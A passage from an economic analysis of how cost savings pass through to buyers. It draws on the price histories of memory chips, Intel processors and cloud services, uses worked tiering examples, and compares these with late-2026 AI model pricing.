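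These rivals put more pressure on Nvidia than on its suppliers. Their chips are usually made by TSMC and use the same kind of memory as Nvidia's, so a developer that switches away from Nvidia may still pay TSMC and SK hynix. Nvidia has increased its supply commitments from $279 billion to $390 billion, which should bring more chips to market but may leave less factory capacity for its competitors.

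Memory makers may lose their unusually high margins once new plants open. Wing notes that three well-funded companies are expanding at the same time, which is how earlier memory booms ended. It predicts that this boom will last longer because customers have signed multi-year contracts and new memory must pass lengthy tests before going into an AI chip.

Automated research could also weaken Nvidia's position. Developers have written much of their software for Nvidia's chips, and moving to another design means rewriting and testing many kernels. AI systems increasingly do this work, so switching should become cheaper. At a gross margin of 75%, a chip that costs Nvidia $25 sells for $100. If competition cut the margin to 50%, the same chip would sell for $50. That would halve the chip cost of each token, as would software that doubled the chip's output.

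## What the history of semiconductor prices shows

For decades, chip makers cut the cost of a transistor, the tiny switch that chips use to store and process data, by 20% to 30% a year. They used the savings differently for memory chips and processors. Memory chips, which hold the data a computer is working on, are nearly identical whoever makes them, and many companies used to sell them. Processors, which carry out a program's instructions, came mostly from Intel, whose only serious rival was AMD.

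Transistors became cheaper because they shrank, as Flamm explains in *Measuring Moore's Law* (2021). Each new generation of manufacturing cut the length and width of the smallest feature on a chip by 30%, so a transistor took up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Processing a square centimetre of silicon cost roughly the same as before, so each transistor cost about half as much. A new generation arrived every three years until the mid-1990s and every two years after that, so the cost per transistor fell by 21% a year at first and then by 29% a year.

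### The price of a chip that keeps improving

Statistical agencies traditionally track the price of each model for as long as it is on sale. This "matched-model" method works if sellers cut the prices of old chips when better ones arrive. Suppose instead that a chip scoring 100 on a speed test costs $300, and a year later it still costs $300 while a new chip scoring 150 sells for the same price. The matched-model index shows no change, although a buyer of the new chip pays a third less for each unit of speed.

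A "hedonic" index avoids this problem by comparing different models and adjusting for their quality. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, estimated this equation for Intel's desktop processors, taking two neighbouring years at a time:

log(price) = a + b × log(performance) + d × (0 in the first year, 1 in the second)

The number d is the change in the natural log of the price for a chip of the same performance. For 2011 and 2012 it was −0.45, a 36% fall in price.

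The choice of method began to matter when Intel largely stopped cutting the prices of its older chips. In 2000 and 2001, it cut the list price of every new desktop model within a year of launch. It did so for about 60% of the models launched between 2004 and 2009, and for only about 20% of those launched from 2010 to 2012. Because the official US index follows individual models, it then showed prices hardly falling.

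| Yearly change in processor prices | 2000–04 | 2004–09 | 2009–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official index | −48% | −26% | −6% |
| Adjusted for performance, first-year prices only | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| Adjusted for performance, all prices | −40% | −42% | −27% |
| Adjusted for technical features, first-year prices only | −41% | −18% | −14% |

Byrne and his co-authors prefer the second row. They suspect that Intel either gave large customers unrecorded discounts on older chips or sold few of them. Their figure for 2009–13 depends heavily on one year, since their estimates imply that prices fell about 64% between 2010 and 2011 and an average of 32% a year in the other three years.

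Flamm disagrees, partly because Intel usually sells most of its chips after a model's first year, so first-year prices may not represent what most buyers paid. He also argues that an index should include the technical features that affect what a chip costs to make. His own index, which does, fell by only 3.5% a year between November 2010 and July 2014. Byrne and colleagues reply that such an index depends heavily on clock speed, the number of basic steps a chip takes per second. Clock speeds stopped rising after 2004 because the chips were getting too hot, but Intel kept improving performance by about 29% a year in other ways.

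Performance is the better measure of what users gained, because it is what they were buying. But the first-year figure covers only buyers of the newest chips. The 27% annual fall, which is calculated from all the prices, is probably closer to what an ordinary buyer saw, though it gives old models that hardly anyone bought as much weight as popular ones.

An index that followed each AI model's list price would go wrong in the same way, because closed models rarely change price after launch.

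### Whether prices followed costs

Prices can fall because chips cost less to make or because their makers accept thinner margins. Company accounts help to separate the two. If operating profit is half of revenue, the price is on average twice the cost, and dividing total costs by the number of transistors sold gives the cost per transistor. For Micron, the largest American maker of memory, and for Intel, the yearly changes were:

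| Chips and period | Cost per transistor | Price per transistor | Price divided by cost | Quality-adjusted price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, 1990–95 | −25% | −14% | +15% | −15% |
| Memory, 1995–2001 | −45% | −53% | −15% | −54% |
| Memory, 2001–04 | −25% | −17% | +11% | −11% |
| Processors, 1988–94 | −32% | −30% | +3% | −30% |
| Processors, 1994–2001 | −35% | −38% | −5% | −63% |
| Processors, 2001–04 | −26% | −17% | +11% | −41% |

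These costs include research and administration, so the table doesn't give a strict pass-through rate, which requires marginal cost. It does show that the gap between price and cost can widen or narrow for years.

Prices can also be misleading about the pace of technical progress. Processor prices fell much more slowly after 2001, even though new manufacturing generations kept arriving every two years. Intel's own figures for its most advanced chips show that production cost per transistor fell by a steady 35% or so a year from 1995 to 2005. The change in prices looked like a slowdown in innovation, but much of it came from Intel's margin, which recovered after a slump in 2001.

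### Memory: the whole saving, but late

To see what the memory figures meant for buyers, suppose that in 1990 a certain amount of memory cost $100 to make and sold for $100. Applying the yearly changes gives:

| Year | Cost | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | $100 | $100 |
| 1995 | $24 | $48 |
| 2001 | $0.67 | $0.51 |
| 2004 | $0.29 | $0.30 |

In 1995, half the price of memory chips was margin, so memory makers appeared to be keeping a large part of the saving from lower production costs. The high margins had paid for new factories, which produced a glut from late 1995. Prices then fell faster than costs, and by 2001 memory makers were selling below cost. By 2004, buyers had received practically all of the saving.

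Memory chip makers couldn't keep selling below cost. Intel and most other American companies left the business in the mid-1980s, when Japanese producers flooded the market. The last European maker filed for bankruptcy in 2009, and the Japanese and most of the Taiwanese also left. By 2011, Samsung, Hynix and Micron had 80% to 90% of world sales.

Memory then stopped getting cheaper for a while. By Flamm's calculations, South Korean export prices fell by 38% a year between 2005 and 2011 but rose by about 2% a year over the next five years. Having fewer competitors may have let the makers keep more of their savings. But transistors were also getting harder to shrink, so there were smaller savings to pass on, and the price data can't show which mattered more.

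Governments also affected how much buyers gained. Memory chip prices fell by more than 40% a year until 1985. Over the next decade, while the United States and Europe were in trade disputes with Asian producers, prices fell more slowly, by 25% a year and then by 17% a year.

Sellers can also keep more of a cost saving by agreeing to limit supply. In the straight-line example from the theory of pass-through, where serving costs fall from $4 to $2, three competing firms would cut their price from $5.50 to $4, while the same firms acting as a monopolist would cut it from $7 to $6. Collusion would immediately raise the price and would reduce the share of later savings that reaches buyers from three quarters to a half.

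Memory makers now face such an accusation. A lawsuit accuses the three companies that control roughly 90% of the world's supply of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, of fixing supply and prices, according to Hunt's *"DRAM oligopolists" are working together to inflate prices and choke supply* (2026). In November 2026, a judge refused to dismiss the case. Tom's Hardware's *Judge denies motion to dismiss DRAM price-fixing lawsuit* reports that the judge found collusion plausible after a 500% surge in prices. The ruling doesn't establish that the companies colluded.

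Proving an agreement may be difficult. Federal courts have twice declined to infer one from memory makers cutting production at the same time, as James (2026) reports in *Inside the history of DRAM price-fixing lawsuits*. Three companies might each make less ordinary memory because the kind that AI chips need earns more, and prices would then rise without any agreement. The new case relies partly on how the companies allocated this AI memory.

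### Processors: a leader and one rival

Between 1988 and 1994, Intel's price per transistor fell almost as fast as its cost, so buyers received most of the saving right away. From 1994 to 2001, buyers gained even more, because the quality-adjusted price fell by 63% a year, much faster than the cost of a transistor. The price probably fell faster because better designs got more performance out of each transistor.

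Aizcorbe (2002), in *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?*, used more detailed data on Intel's processors and found that the company's markups shrank substantially during the 1990s. Nearly all the rest of the price fall came from improvements in chip quality, and very little from a lower cost of making each chip.

AMD caught up with Intel for a time. It was the first to sell a 64-bit desktop design, which can use much more memory, and in 2005 it released a chip with two processors in one, a year before Intel's Core 2 Duo. Competition from the Core 2 Duo then pushed AMD's prices down. AMD's most expensive chip sold for just over $1,000 in June 2006 but little more than $200 in October, three months after the Core 2 Duo went on sale.

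Buyers of the best chips gained less than that suggests. The number of chips priced between $400 and $1,000 fell from twelve in June to two in October. Flamm cites research showing that Intel earned back its investment in the new design mainly by removing most of these mid-priced chips, so that people who wanted a fast chip had to buy one of the most expensive. Overall, prices did fall faster for a while. Flamm's index fell by about 10% a year before the launch and by 35% a year between January 2006 and January 2009.

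After that, AMD was a much weaker threat, and from about 2010 Intel worked hard to raise its margins. Two Intel presentations to investors contain different cost figures, which imply that its cost per transistor fell by 13% to 19% a year from 2010 to 2014. Very little of that saving reached buyers if Flamm's index is right, but if the index of Byrne and colleagues is right, buyers still gained a lot from better designs. Flamm leaves open whether the cost savings had shrunk or Intel was passing on less of them.

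Even a real price cut may not reach the user. Intel paid rebates to computer makers that bought only its chips. According to a complaint by the US financial regulator, the rebates to one of them, Dell, had grown to about three quarters of Dell's operating income by 2006. The rebates brought Intel's effective price below its list price, but how much computer buyers gained depended on how much of the saving Dell passed on.

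### Intel without AMD

In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, Goettler and Gordon (2011) asked what would have happened if AMD had never existed. They built a model in which Intel and AMD choose their prices and research spending every three months, while computer owners decide whether to upgrade or wait for something better. They chose the model's settings to match actual prices, market shares and rates of improvement from 1993 to 2004, then simulated the industry 10,000 times with and without AMD.

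| | Intel and AMD | Intel alone |
|---|---|---|
| Average price | $194 | $297 |
| Gross margin | 77% | 85% |
| Chance of a better top chip each quarter | 60% | 62% |
| Buyers' share of the total gain | 88% | 83% |

Without AMD, Intel would have charged about 50% more, and buyers would have been worse off by $12 billion a year, but Intel would have improved its chips 4.2% faster. Processors don't wear out, so Intel competes mainly with the chips its customers already own. To sell them new ones, it has to offer something clearly better, and as a monopolist it could charge more for the upgrade.

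The finding would not hold in a market with enough people buying their first computer. The monopolist could have sold to them without improving its chips as quickly, so it would have innovated less than the two rivals. Competition also leads to more innovation in the model if buyers care a lot about quality and little about price.

The pace of innovation also depends on how easily the companies can learn from each other. Intel and AMD license many of their inventions to each other, which helps whichever is behind. When Goettler and Gordon removed this help from a model of two equally capable firms, one firm eventually fell so far behind that it gave up, and the leader then cut its own research. Innovation slowed by about an eighth.

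Intel kept more than three quarters of the price as gross margin, about as much as Nvidia does now, yet buyers received 88% of the total gain. Both are possible because gross margin compares the price with the cost of production, while the buyers' share compares it with what the chip was worth to them. In the model, innovation raised a monopolist's profits by only 2.6% but raised consumer surplus by 64%, which fits Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep little of the value they create. Goettler and Gordon warn that nobody can reliably measure the total value of processors to their users, so the differences between scenarios are more trustworthy than the shares.

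### Chips made worse on purpose

Intel sold dozens of processor models but made them from only a few designs. Some of the variety came from tiny manufacturing flaws, which leave some chips slower than others or with parts that don't work. Intel switched off the faulty parts and sold those chips for less. Flamm notes that some manufacturers also switch off working parts when customers want more cheap chips than the factory has produced with flaws.

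A seller may offer a limited chip even though it costs as much to make as a full one. To see why, and who gains, suppose that a chip costs $50 to make. Professionals would pay $500 for the full version and $200 for a limited one, while households would pay $150 for either.

With 100 professionals and 100 households as potential buyers, a seller with only one version of a chip earns the most by charging $500, and households don't buy one. If it adds a limited version at $150, it has to lower the price of the full version to $450, or professionals would buy the limited version instead. Households can now buy a chip, professionals save $50, and the seller's profit rises from $45,000 to $50,000.

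With 400 households, professionals are worse off when the seller offers two versions. A seller with one version would now charge everyone $150, because that earns $50,000, compared with $45,000 at the higher price. With two versions it earns $80,000, and professionals pay $450 for a chip they would otherwise have bought for $150. So a limited version can bring in people who couldn't afford the product, but it can also let the seller charge more to people who would have bought it anyway.

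Cheaper production might not help either group of buyers. If the cost fell from $50 to $30, the seller's most profitable prices would still be $150 and $450, because they depend only on what buyers are willing to pay. AI developers that sell economy and flagship models could face the same incentive. They may also have good technical reasons to offer a smaller model, which costs less to run, whereas a chip with working parts switched off costs no less to make.

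### How far the comparison with AI goes

The semiconductor and AI industries have similar cost structures. Designing an advanced chip cost less than $30 million in 2004 and about $270 million in 2014, all of it spent before the first sale. Products also go out of date quickly in both industries. In Goettler and Gordon's data, processor performance doubled about every seven quarters. Because of rising costs, only Samsung, Intel and TSMC were still developing the most advanced manufacturing for processors by 2019.

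Savings can spread much faster in AI, because software costs almost nothing to copy. A better chip helped people only once they bought a new computer, which they did about every 3.3 years. Customers can benefit from a better kernel without buying anything new, and a rival that learns the method can use it without building a factory. The long delays in the memory market are therefore probably a poor guide to how quickly software savings will spread, although AI still needs chips and data centres, which can go through the same cycles of shortage and glut.

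Goettler and Gordon's result about monopoly is also hard to apply to AI. People who own a chip can keep using it for only the price of electricity, but AI customers pay again for every token. When companies in the model set prices as if today's sales didn't reduce tomorrow's, which is closer to how tokens sell, the rivals innovated slightly faster than the monopolist. Open-weight models are the main exception, because anyone who has downloaded one can keep using it, and a developer has to offer something better to win that user back.

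Cheaper computers made it cheaper to simulate and engineer the next generation of chips, which Flamm describes as a self-reinforcing process. But people still designed the chips, and they worked to a shared plan. From the early 1990s, an American research consortium, and later an international one, coordinated the companies that supplied materials, machines and software, which helped to shorten the industry's manufacturing cycle from three years to two. By contrast, a saving found by an AI developer's unreleased model is at first available only to that developer.

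## What the history of cloud prices shows

Cloud companies rent out computers, storage and databases over the internet and charge customers for what they use. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has about 28% of the world market, Microsoft's Azure 21% and Google Cloud 14% (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*). Renting out computing resembles selling tokens more than chip making does, because customers pay each time they use it. The main equipment cloud companies use has also become much cheaper over the years, so cloud prices are a second test of who gains when costs fall.

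### From price cuts to new machines

Amazon opened AWS in 2006. The Register's *Amazon* (2013) reported that AWS had cut prices 31 times by April 2013, a figure Amazon publicized after Microsoft lowered its own prices. The count had reached 44 by July 2014, according to Mangalindan (2014). These totals don't measure how much customers saved, because a small cut to one service counts as much as a large cut to several.

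The largest round of price cuts came in March 2014. Google complained that hardware costs had improved by 20% to 30% a year over the previous five years, while cloud prices had fallen by only 8% a year. It cut the price of its rented machines by 32% (AIwire, 2014). The next day, AWS (2014) announced cuts of 10% to 40% for most machines, and average cuts of 51% for storage and 28% for databases.

Andy Jassy, who ran AWS, played down the idea that it was cutting prices in response to competitors. He said AWS passed the savings on to customers whenever it reduced its own costs, according to TechCentral.ie's *Amazon counters Google with its own cloud price cuts* (2014). But InfoQ (2014) cites a comparison in which Amazon's and Google's new hourly prices for standard machines were identical. That looks more like a response to a rival than a coincidence in their costs.

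The price war then slowed. Google cut machine prices by about 10% in October 2014, citing more efficient data centres and cheaper hardware (Google, 2014), and by up to 30% the next year. In January 2016, AWS took about 5% off three types of machine, and Fortune (2016) wrote that the "price-cutting frenzy" of two and three years earlier had died down.

Customers' bills fell by less than the headline price cuts. The research firm 451 Research tracked the cost of everything a typical web application needs. After one round of cuts by Google and changes at AWS, the application cost only 1.5% less than two months earlier, according to Digitalisation World's *451 Research's December Cloud Price Index falls 1.32%*.

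Customers could also pay less by reserving machines for a fixed term. In 2014, reserving an AWS machine for one year saved up to 45% compared with the hourly price, and three years saved up to 60%. New types of machine often did more work for about the same price as the old ones. By 2025, most of the monthly changes in the three companies' catalogues were new products or regions rather than price changes, according to S&P Global.

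### How fast quality-adjusted prices fell

Byrne, Corrado and Sichel (2021), in *The Rise of Cloud Computing*, used archived web pages to collect AWS's quarterly prices from 2009 to 2016. They gathered 4,079 prices for rented machines, 5,340 for databases and 445 for storage, in three American regions. They built hedonic indexes for machines and databases, like the one for Intel's processors. These indexes adjust for features such as processor power and memory, and compare neighbouring quarters instead of years. The quality of a terabyte of storage hardly changes, so they tracked the price of each quantity of storage directly.

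| AWS product | Yearly change, 2009–13 | Yearly change, 2014–16 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented machines | −5.1% | −10.5% | −6.9% |
| Databases (from 2010) | −3.3% | −22.6% | −11.6% |
| Storage | −12.1% | −25.1% | −17.3% |

All three AWS prices fell faster starting in 2014, the year Microsoft and Google began to post their cloud prices online. Byrne and colleagues suspect that AWS was responding to this competition. The timing fits, but data from one company can't rule out that AWS's costs also began to fall faster.

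The average price declines for rented machines don't quite match the paper's quarterly index. The index falls from 100 to 48.7 in 7.75 years, which is 8.9% a year rather than the reported average of 6.9%.

Most of the fall came in two steps. The index dropped 28% at the start of 2014, stayed the same for seven quarters and dropped another 13% in early 2016. AWS cut its list prices by only about 5% that January, and only for some machines. The number of machine prices in the data rose from 220 to 298 in the same quarter, so new types of machine probably account for much of the difference.

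The study covers only hourly prices without a commitment, and it weights every type of machine equally because AWS doesn't publish how much it sells of each. A customer who switched from hourly rental to a three-year reservation could save 60% immediately, but that saving would not show up in the index. After that, the customer's price would probably follow the general trend.

In *Cloud Computing and National Accounting*, Coyle and Nguyen (2018) built price indexes for cloud services, including one for AWS machines in Britain. They later reported that quality-adjusted prices had been falling rapidly. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that some cloud services had become more expensive in recent years and others cheaper.

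### How much of the saving reached customers

According to Google's figures, cloud prices fell by 8% a year while hardware costs fell by around 25%. Customers may have received more than the roughly one-third of the saving that these rates suggest, because hardware is only part of the cost of a cloud service. Urs Hölzle, who ran Google's technical infrastructure, accepted that the two rates should differ because a cloud also has to be maintained, but thought they should be closer.

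Calculating a pass-through rate requires amounts of money. Suppose a machine rented for $1.00 an hour in early 2009, and 50 cents of that paid for hardware. If hardware costs fell by 25% a year, the hardware would cost 12 cents an hour after five years, a saving of 38 cents. If the rental price fell by 8% a year, it would drop by 34 cents over the same period. The pass-through rate would be 34 cents divided by 38 cents, or about 0.9.

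The 50% share is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. The result also depends on whether prices fell 8% a year, as Google said, or 5.1%, as Byrne and colleagues estimated for AWS machines through 2013.

| Hardware's share of the original price | Saving after five years | Pass-through if prices fell 8% a year | Pass-through if prices fell 5.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23 cents | 1.5 | 1.0 |
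| 50% | 38 cents | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 70% | 53 cents | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The measurement date matters just as much. With a 50% share, pass-through at AWS was about 0.6 at the end of 2013 and above 1.1 one quarter later, after the price drop. An analyst could have concluded at the end of 2013 that AWS was keeping a large part of the saving, and a quarter later that it was giving customers more than all of it.

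AWS's accounts allow a rough check for the following years. Amazon's annual report for 2016 implies that AWS's operating margin rose from about 10% in 2014 to about 25% in 2016. Over the same period, the average quality-adjusted price of a machine fell by 13%. If this was typical of AWS's prices, a service that sold for $1.00 and cost 90 cents to provide in 2014 sold for 87 cents and cost 65 cents in 2016. The price fell by 13 cents and the cost by 25 cents, a rate of 0.5. Database and storage prices fell by more than 20% after the cuts of spring 2014. If all of AWS's prices had fallen by 21%, the rate would be 0.7.

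If AWS had passed on the full saving of 25 cents, its margin would still have risen a little, to 13%. Its actual margin of 25% suggests that it kept a good part of the saving, despite Jassy's description of its policy.

This check is also imperfect because operating costs include research, sales and administration. AWS could spread these over much higher sales in 2016, so the cost of serving one more customer probably fell by less than the average cost. The price war probably also made AWS's margin unusually low in 2014. Customers probably received between 50% and 90% of the saving, but reasonable assumptions can produce anything from 40% to 150%.

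### Why customers rarely leave

The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) found that competition in the British market was not working well. AWS and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of the market for basic computing infrastructure in Britain and the European Economic Area, while Google had 5% to 10%. AWS and Microsoft had earned returns substantially above their cost of capital for years. Fewer than 1% of customers changed provider in a year.

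British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024. The CMA calculated that if prices were 5% higher than in a market that worked well, customers would overpay by about £500 million a year. The 5% was an illustration, not an estimate of the actual overcharge.

One obstacle to leaving was the "egress fee", a charge for moving data out of a provider's cloud. These fees matter most to small customers and those that store a lot of data, because the fees are large compared with the rest of their bills. Switching can also require a customer to rewrite software and retrain staff, because each provider's services have their own features and interfaces.

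Providers also give discounts to customers that promise to spend a certain amount. The CMA found that these agreements can influence where customers run their software, but that rivals can still compete profitably for those customers. It concluded that the agreements in their current form didn't harm competition. These discounts can pass on savings, but only to customers that can commit to the spending.

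The CMA objected more strongly to how Microsoft licenses its software. AWS and Google sometimes paid Microsoft more for a product than Microsoft charged its own cloud customers for it, and they passed on at least part of that cost. Microsoft could therefore make its rivals' services more expensive without changing the prices its own cloud customers paid.

When existing customers can't easily leave, a provider has a reason to avoid general price cuts. Suppose its existing customers spend $100 million a year, new customers are about to spend $30 million, and 70% of the current price covers costs. At current prices, the provider wins half of the new business and earns $4.5 million on it. With a 10% price cut, it would win all of the new business and earn $6 million, but it would collect $10 million less from existing customers. If the provider offers the lower price only on a new type of machine,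 it can win the new customers and lose much less, as long as most existing customers stay on the old machines.

This may partly explain why general price cuts became rarer as the market matured. In the early years, providers had few existing customers, so a price cut lost them little revenue, and each new customer it attracted might stay for a long time.

### What regulators did and how the providers replied

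The 2025 decision recommended investigating whether AWS and Microsoft should face special rules. The CMA instead accepted voluntary changes, which it set out in *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). Both companies agreed to charge British customers nothing for moving their data out when they switch, for at least 180 days, up from 60 at Microsoft and 90 at AWS. They would also connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's, and reduce the fees for moving data between clouds that a customer uses at the same time.

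Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* that, by October 2026, AWS and Microsoft had dropped the fees for leaving and connected their data centres to Google's. The CMA still wanted them to make it easier to manage logins across clouds and to move systems between providers. AWS welcomed the update and said it had kept investing in tools that work across clouds. Microsoft welcomed the finding that its cloud position didn't call for special rules but disputes the CMA's separate proposal to regulate its business software.

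*Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive* (Hogg and Bulla, 2026) argues that removing egress fees does little for competition and that lawmakers should address how large providers bundle their products. The CMA's findings partly support this argument, since a customer that pays nothing to move its data may still have to rewrite its software.

The European Union went further on 8 December 2026 and named AWS and Azure "gatekeepers", which makes them subject to its Digital Markets Act. The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* gives the services' proprietary technical features as one reason businesses find it hard to switch. The companies have six months to comply with rules that include letting customers move their data continuously, or they could face fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. *Amazon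 and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU's Big Tech gatekeeper rules* (Foo, 2026) reports that Amazon said it would challenge the decision in court and that Microsoft criticized regulators for ignoring Google Cloud's growing power.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI developers price their models similarly, keeping list prices the same for long periods and often passing on savings through new versions or discounts. The cloud figures suggest that pass-through should be measured over several years, because a single quarter can completely change the estimate. They also fit the prediction that prices fall faster when strong rivals arrive.

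AI customers can switch much more easily than cloud customers, because a cloud provider stores a company's data and runs its software, while a model may receive only the text needed for one task. Many companies already pay two AI developers, though some use one model for nearly everything. If a developer offers a lower price only on a new model, its existing customers can often move to that model within days, so it is less able than a cloud provider to keep them paying the old price. Savings from lower costs could therefore reach customers faster with AI models than they did with cloud services.

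That advantage could shrink if developers persuade customers to keep their data, instructions and automated work on one developer's platform. But the CMA expects AI coding agents to reduce the engineering work needed to switch clouds, at least to some extent, and the same agents could help a company adapt its software to a different model.

All three cloud companies could benefit from cheaper hardware, but a saving from automated research may at first go to only one developer. In theory, a firm with competitors passes on less of a saving that it alone has than of one its rivals share. The cloud estimate of half to nine-tenths is therefore a better guide to prices after rivals have caught up than to prices in the first few months.

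## Which users the saving reaches

A developer that passes on half of a saving on average may pass on all of it to some buyers and none to others. It sells several models at very different prices, gives one away, and can cut one price without changing the rest. Who gains depends partly on how these models compete with each other.

### Why one price falls and another doesn't

A seller usually can't tell which customers would pay more. *Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978) showed how the seller can get customers to sort themselves by offering a cheap version and a better, more expensive one, as in the earlier example of full and limited chips.

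Suppose a developer has one keen buyer and one casual buyer. All amounts are in dollars a month.

| | Flagship model | Basic model |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the keen buyer | $30 | $12 |
| Value to the casual buyer | $10 | $8 |
| Serving cost | $10 | $3 |

A single seller can charge the casual buyer the full $8 for the basic model. The keen buyer would come out $4 ahead by buying the basic model at that price, so the seller has to offer the flagship at a price that leaves the keen buyer at least $4 ahead too. The seller therefore charges $26 for the flagship instead of $30, earning $16 on it and $5 on the basic model.

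If automated research then halves both serving costs, the seller changes neither price, because the buyers value the models as before and there are no other buyers to attract. It keeps the whole $6.50 saving. The monopolist in the straight-line example passed on half of its saving only because a lower price brought in extra sales.

If rivals sell the basic model at cost, its price is $3 and the keen buyer could gain $9 by buying it. The flagship's seller can then charge only $21, even though no rival sells a flagship. When everyone's costs halve, the basic model's price falls to $1.50 and the flagship's to $19.50.

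| Market | Costs | Basic price | Flagship price | Keen buyer's surplus | Casual buyer's surplus | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single seller | Full | $8 | $26 | $4 | $0 | $21 |
| Single seller | Halved | $8 | $26 | $4 | $0 | $27.50 |
| Rivals sell basic models | Full | $3 | $21 | $9 | $5 | $11 |
| Rivals sell basic models | Halved | $1.50 | $19.50 | $10.50 | $6.50 | $14.50 |

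Competition in cheap models therefore lowers flagship prices, but the $5 saving on serving the flagship does not. The flagship's price is always $18 above the basic model's, because the keen buyer values the flagship at $18 more. If the flagship alone had become cheaper to serve, its price would have stayed at $21.

McAfee (2007), in *Pricing Damaged Goods*, found the same link in a market with many buyers, where both versions cost the same to produce. Costs affected the better version's price only through the price of the lower-priced one. In practice, flagship AI models cost more to serve than basic ones, and some customers are undecided between the two, so a developer would have some reason to cut the flagship's price if it became cheaper to serve.

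Improving the basic model can help the keen buyer more than making it cheaper. If distillation raised the basic model's value to the keen buyer from $12 to $15, the flagship's price would fall by $3, from $21 to $18. Halving everyone's costs lowered that price by only $1.50.

Du suggests that flagship prices have followed no steady trend because developers charge extra for reasoning and sell different versions to different customers. The example shows how that could happen even if serving costs fell equally fast in every tier.

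### New tiers and deliberate limits

A fall in costs can also lead a seller to launch a cheaper tier. Suppose there are ten keen buyers and seven casual ones, and no rivals. At the original costs, the seller earns $200 by offering only the flagship at $30. Adding a basic model would reduce that to $195, because the seller would have to take $4 off the flagship for all ten keen buyers. After costs halve, the flagship alone earns $250 and the two models together earn $255.50, so the seller adds the basic model at $8 and cuts the flagship to $26. Each keen buyer saves $4 as a result, though none of them buys the basic model.

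*Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996) showed that everyone can gain even when a seller makes the cheap version worse on purpose. The article is known for the story of a laser printer that IBM introduced in 1990, retold in the University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017). The printer was much cheaper than the existing model and half as fast, because IBM had added chips to slow it down. *PC Magazine* found that the two were otherwise identical.

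Buyers can also lose. In the example with one buyer of each kind, suppose the single seller stops the basic model from working on long tasks. The basic model's value then falls from $12 to $9 for the keen buyer, but only from $8 to $7 for the casual buyer. The seller can now charge $7 for the basic model and $28 for the flagship. At the original costs, the seller's profit rises from $21 to $22, while the keen buyer is $2 worse off.

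Such a limit works best if it bothers keen buyers much more than casual ones. McAfee shows that a seller does better without a cheap version if it costs as much to produce as the full version and is worth the same fraction of the full version to every buyer. A cap on long tasks could make an AI model nearly useless to a software company without affecting someone who wants a recipe. Rivals with good basic models make this strategy harder, because they can sell those models without the cap.

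However, competition may make the best models worse. *Screening in digital monopolies* (Dall’Ara and Sartori, 2026) studies products that cost a lot to develop but nothing to copy or degrade. It finds that competition forces the leading firm to give away any quality that a competitor could also supply. More buyers get the undegraded product, but the best product is worse than a monopolist's would have been. For AI, this is more a possible risk than a likely outcome, because models cost money to serve and developers don't appear to be underinvesting in research.

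### What the tiers cost in late 2026

OpenAI's late-November rate card for large companies covers four current tiers. Prices are per million tokens.

| Model | Text written | New text read | Stored text read |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $40 | $8 | 40 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $10 | $2 | 10 cents |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $5 | $1 | 5 cents |
| GPT-6 Luna | 50 cents | 10 cents | 1 cent |

A token written by Astra costs 80 times as much as one written by Luna. In September the ratio was 100, because the first version of Astra cost $50 per million tokens written (and $10 per million read). Sol's and Luna's basic rates haven't changed since then.

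In the example, a cheaper or better basic model brought the flagship's price down. This time the flagship's price fell although the economy model's did not, so competition from rival flagships is a more likely cause. Willison (2026) noted in *GPT‑6 Astra* that OpenAI launched Astra at the same price as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* now lists the newest Fable at $8 and $40, again the same as Astra. The two companies' costs are unlikely to have matched to the dollar twice, so competition probably explains the matching prices.

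Some of the cuts mainly helped customers who run agents, AI systems that work through long tasks and reread the same text many times. The price of reading stored text fell by 60% between the two versions of Astra. For an agent that reads 300 tokens for each one it writes, with 90% of the tokens it reads already stored, the average price fell by 37%, excluding the charge for storing the text. Someone who asks short, separate questions saved only 20%. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that with Fable 5.1, Anthropic cut the price of rereading text by 75% and left its other prices unchanged. Customers with short questions therefore saved nothing.

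Developers also charge for speed. OpenAI's *Flagship models* gives rates that imply a tenfold range for the same model.

| How soon GPT-6.2 Astra answers | Price per million tokens written |
|---|---|
| Within eight hours | $24 |
| Within two hours | $28 |
| Standard | $40 |
| Fast | $80 |
| Ultrafast, until the end of February 2027 | $120 |
| Ultrafast, from March 2027 | $240 |

Anthropic likewise charges double for a mode that makes Fable 5.2 up to 2.5 times as fast. Part of the difference reflects costs, because a chip handles fewer requests at once when responses have to be fast, while work that can wait can run on chips that would otherwise be idle. But OpenAI has already announced the date when the ultrafast price will double, and that looks more like the end of an introductory offer than a change in cost.

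A seller can also delay a cheaper service on purpose. McAfee had heard that FedEx held back its cheaper packages so that they wouldn't arrive early, and tested this by sending next-day and second-day packages to four places. Three of the second-day packages waited in Los Angeles for a day and then travelled as fast as the next-day ones. An outsider can't run the same test on an AI developer without knowing how busy its chips are.

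### People who pay little or nothing

| ChatGPT plan, September 2026 | US price per month | Main model for chat | Advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Yes, in many countries |
| Go | $8 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Yes, in many countries |
| Plus | $20 | GPT-5.6 Sol | No |
| Pro | $100 or $200 | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | No |

The prices and models come from Toolradar's *ChatGPT pricing* (2026), and the advertising rules come from OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. Plus also cost $20 in January, so its subscribers received any saving as better models or higher limits.

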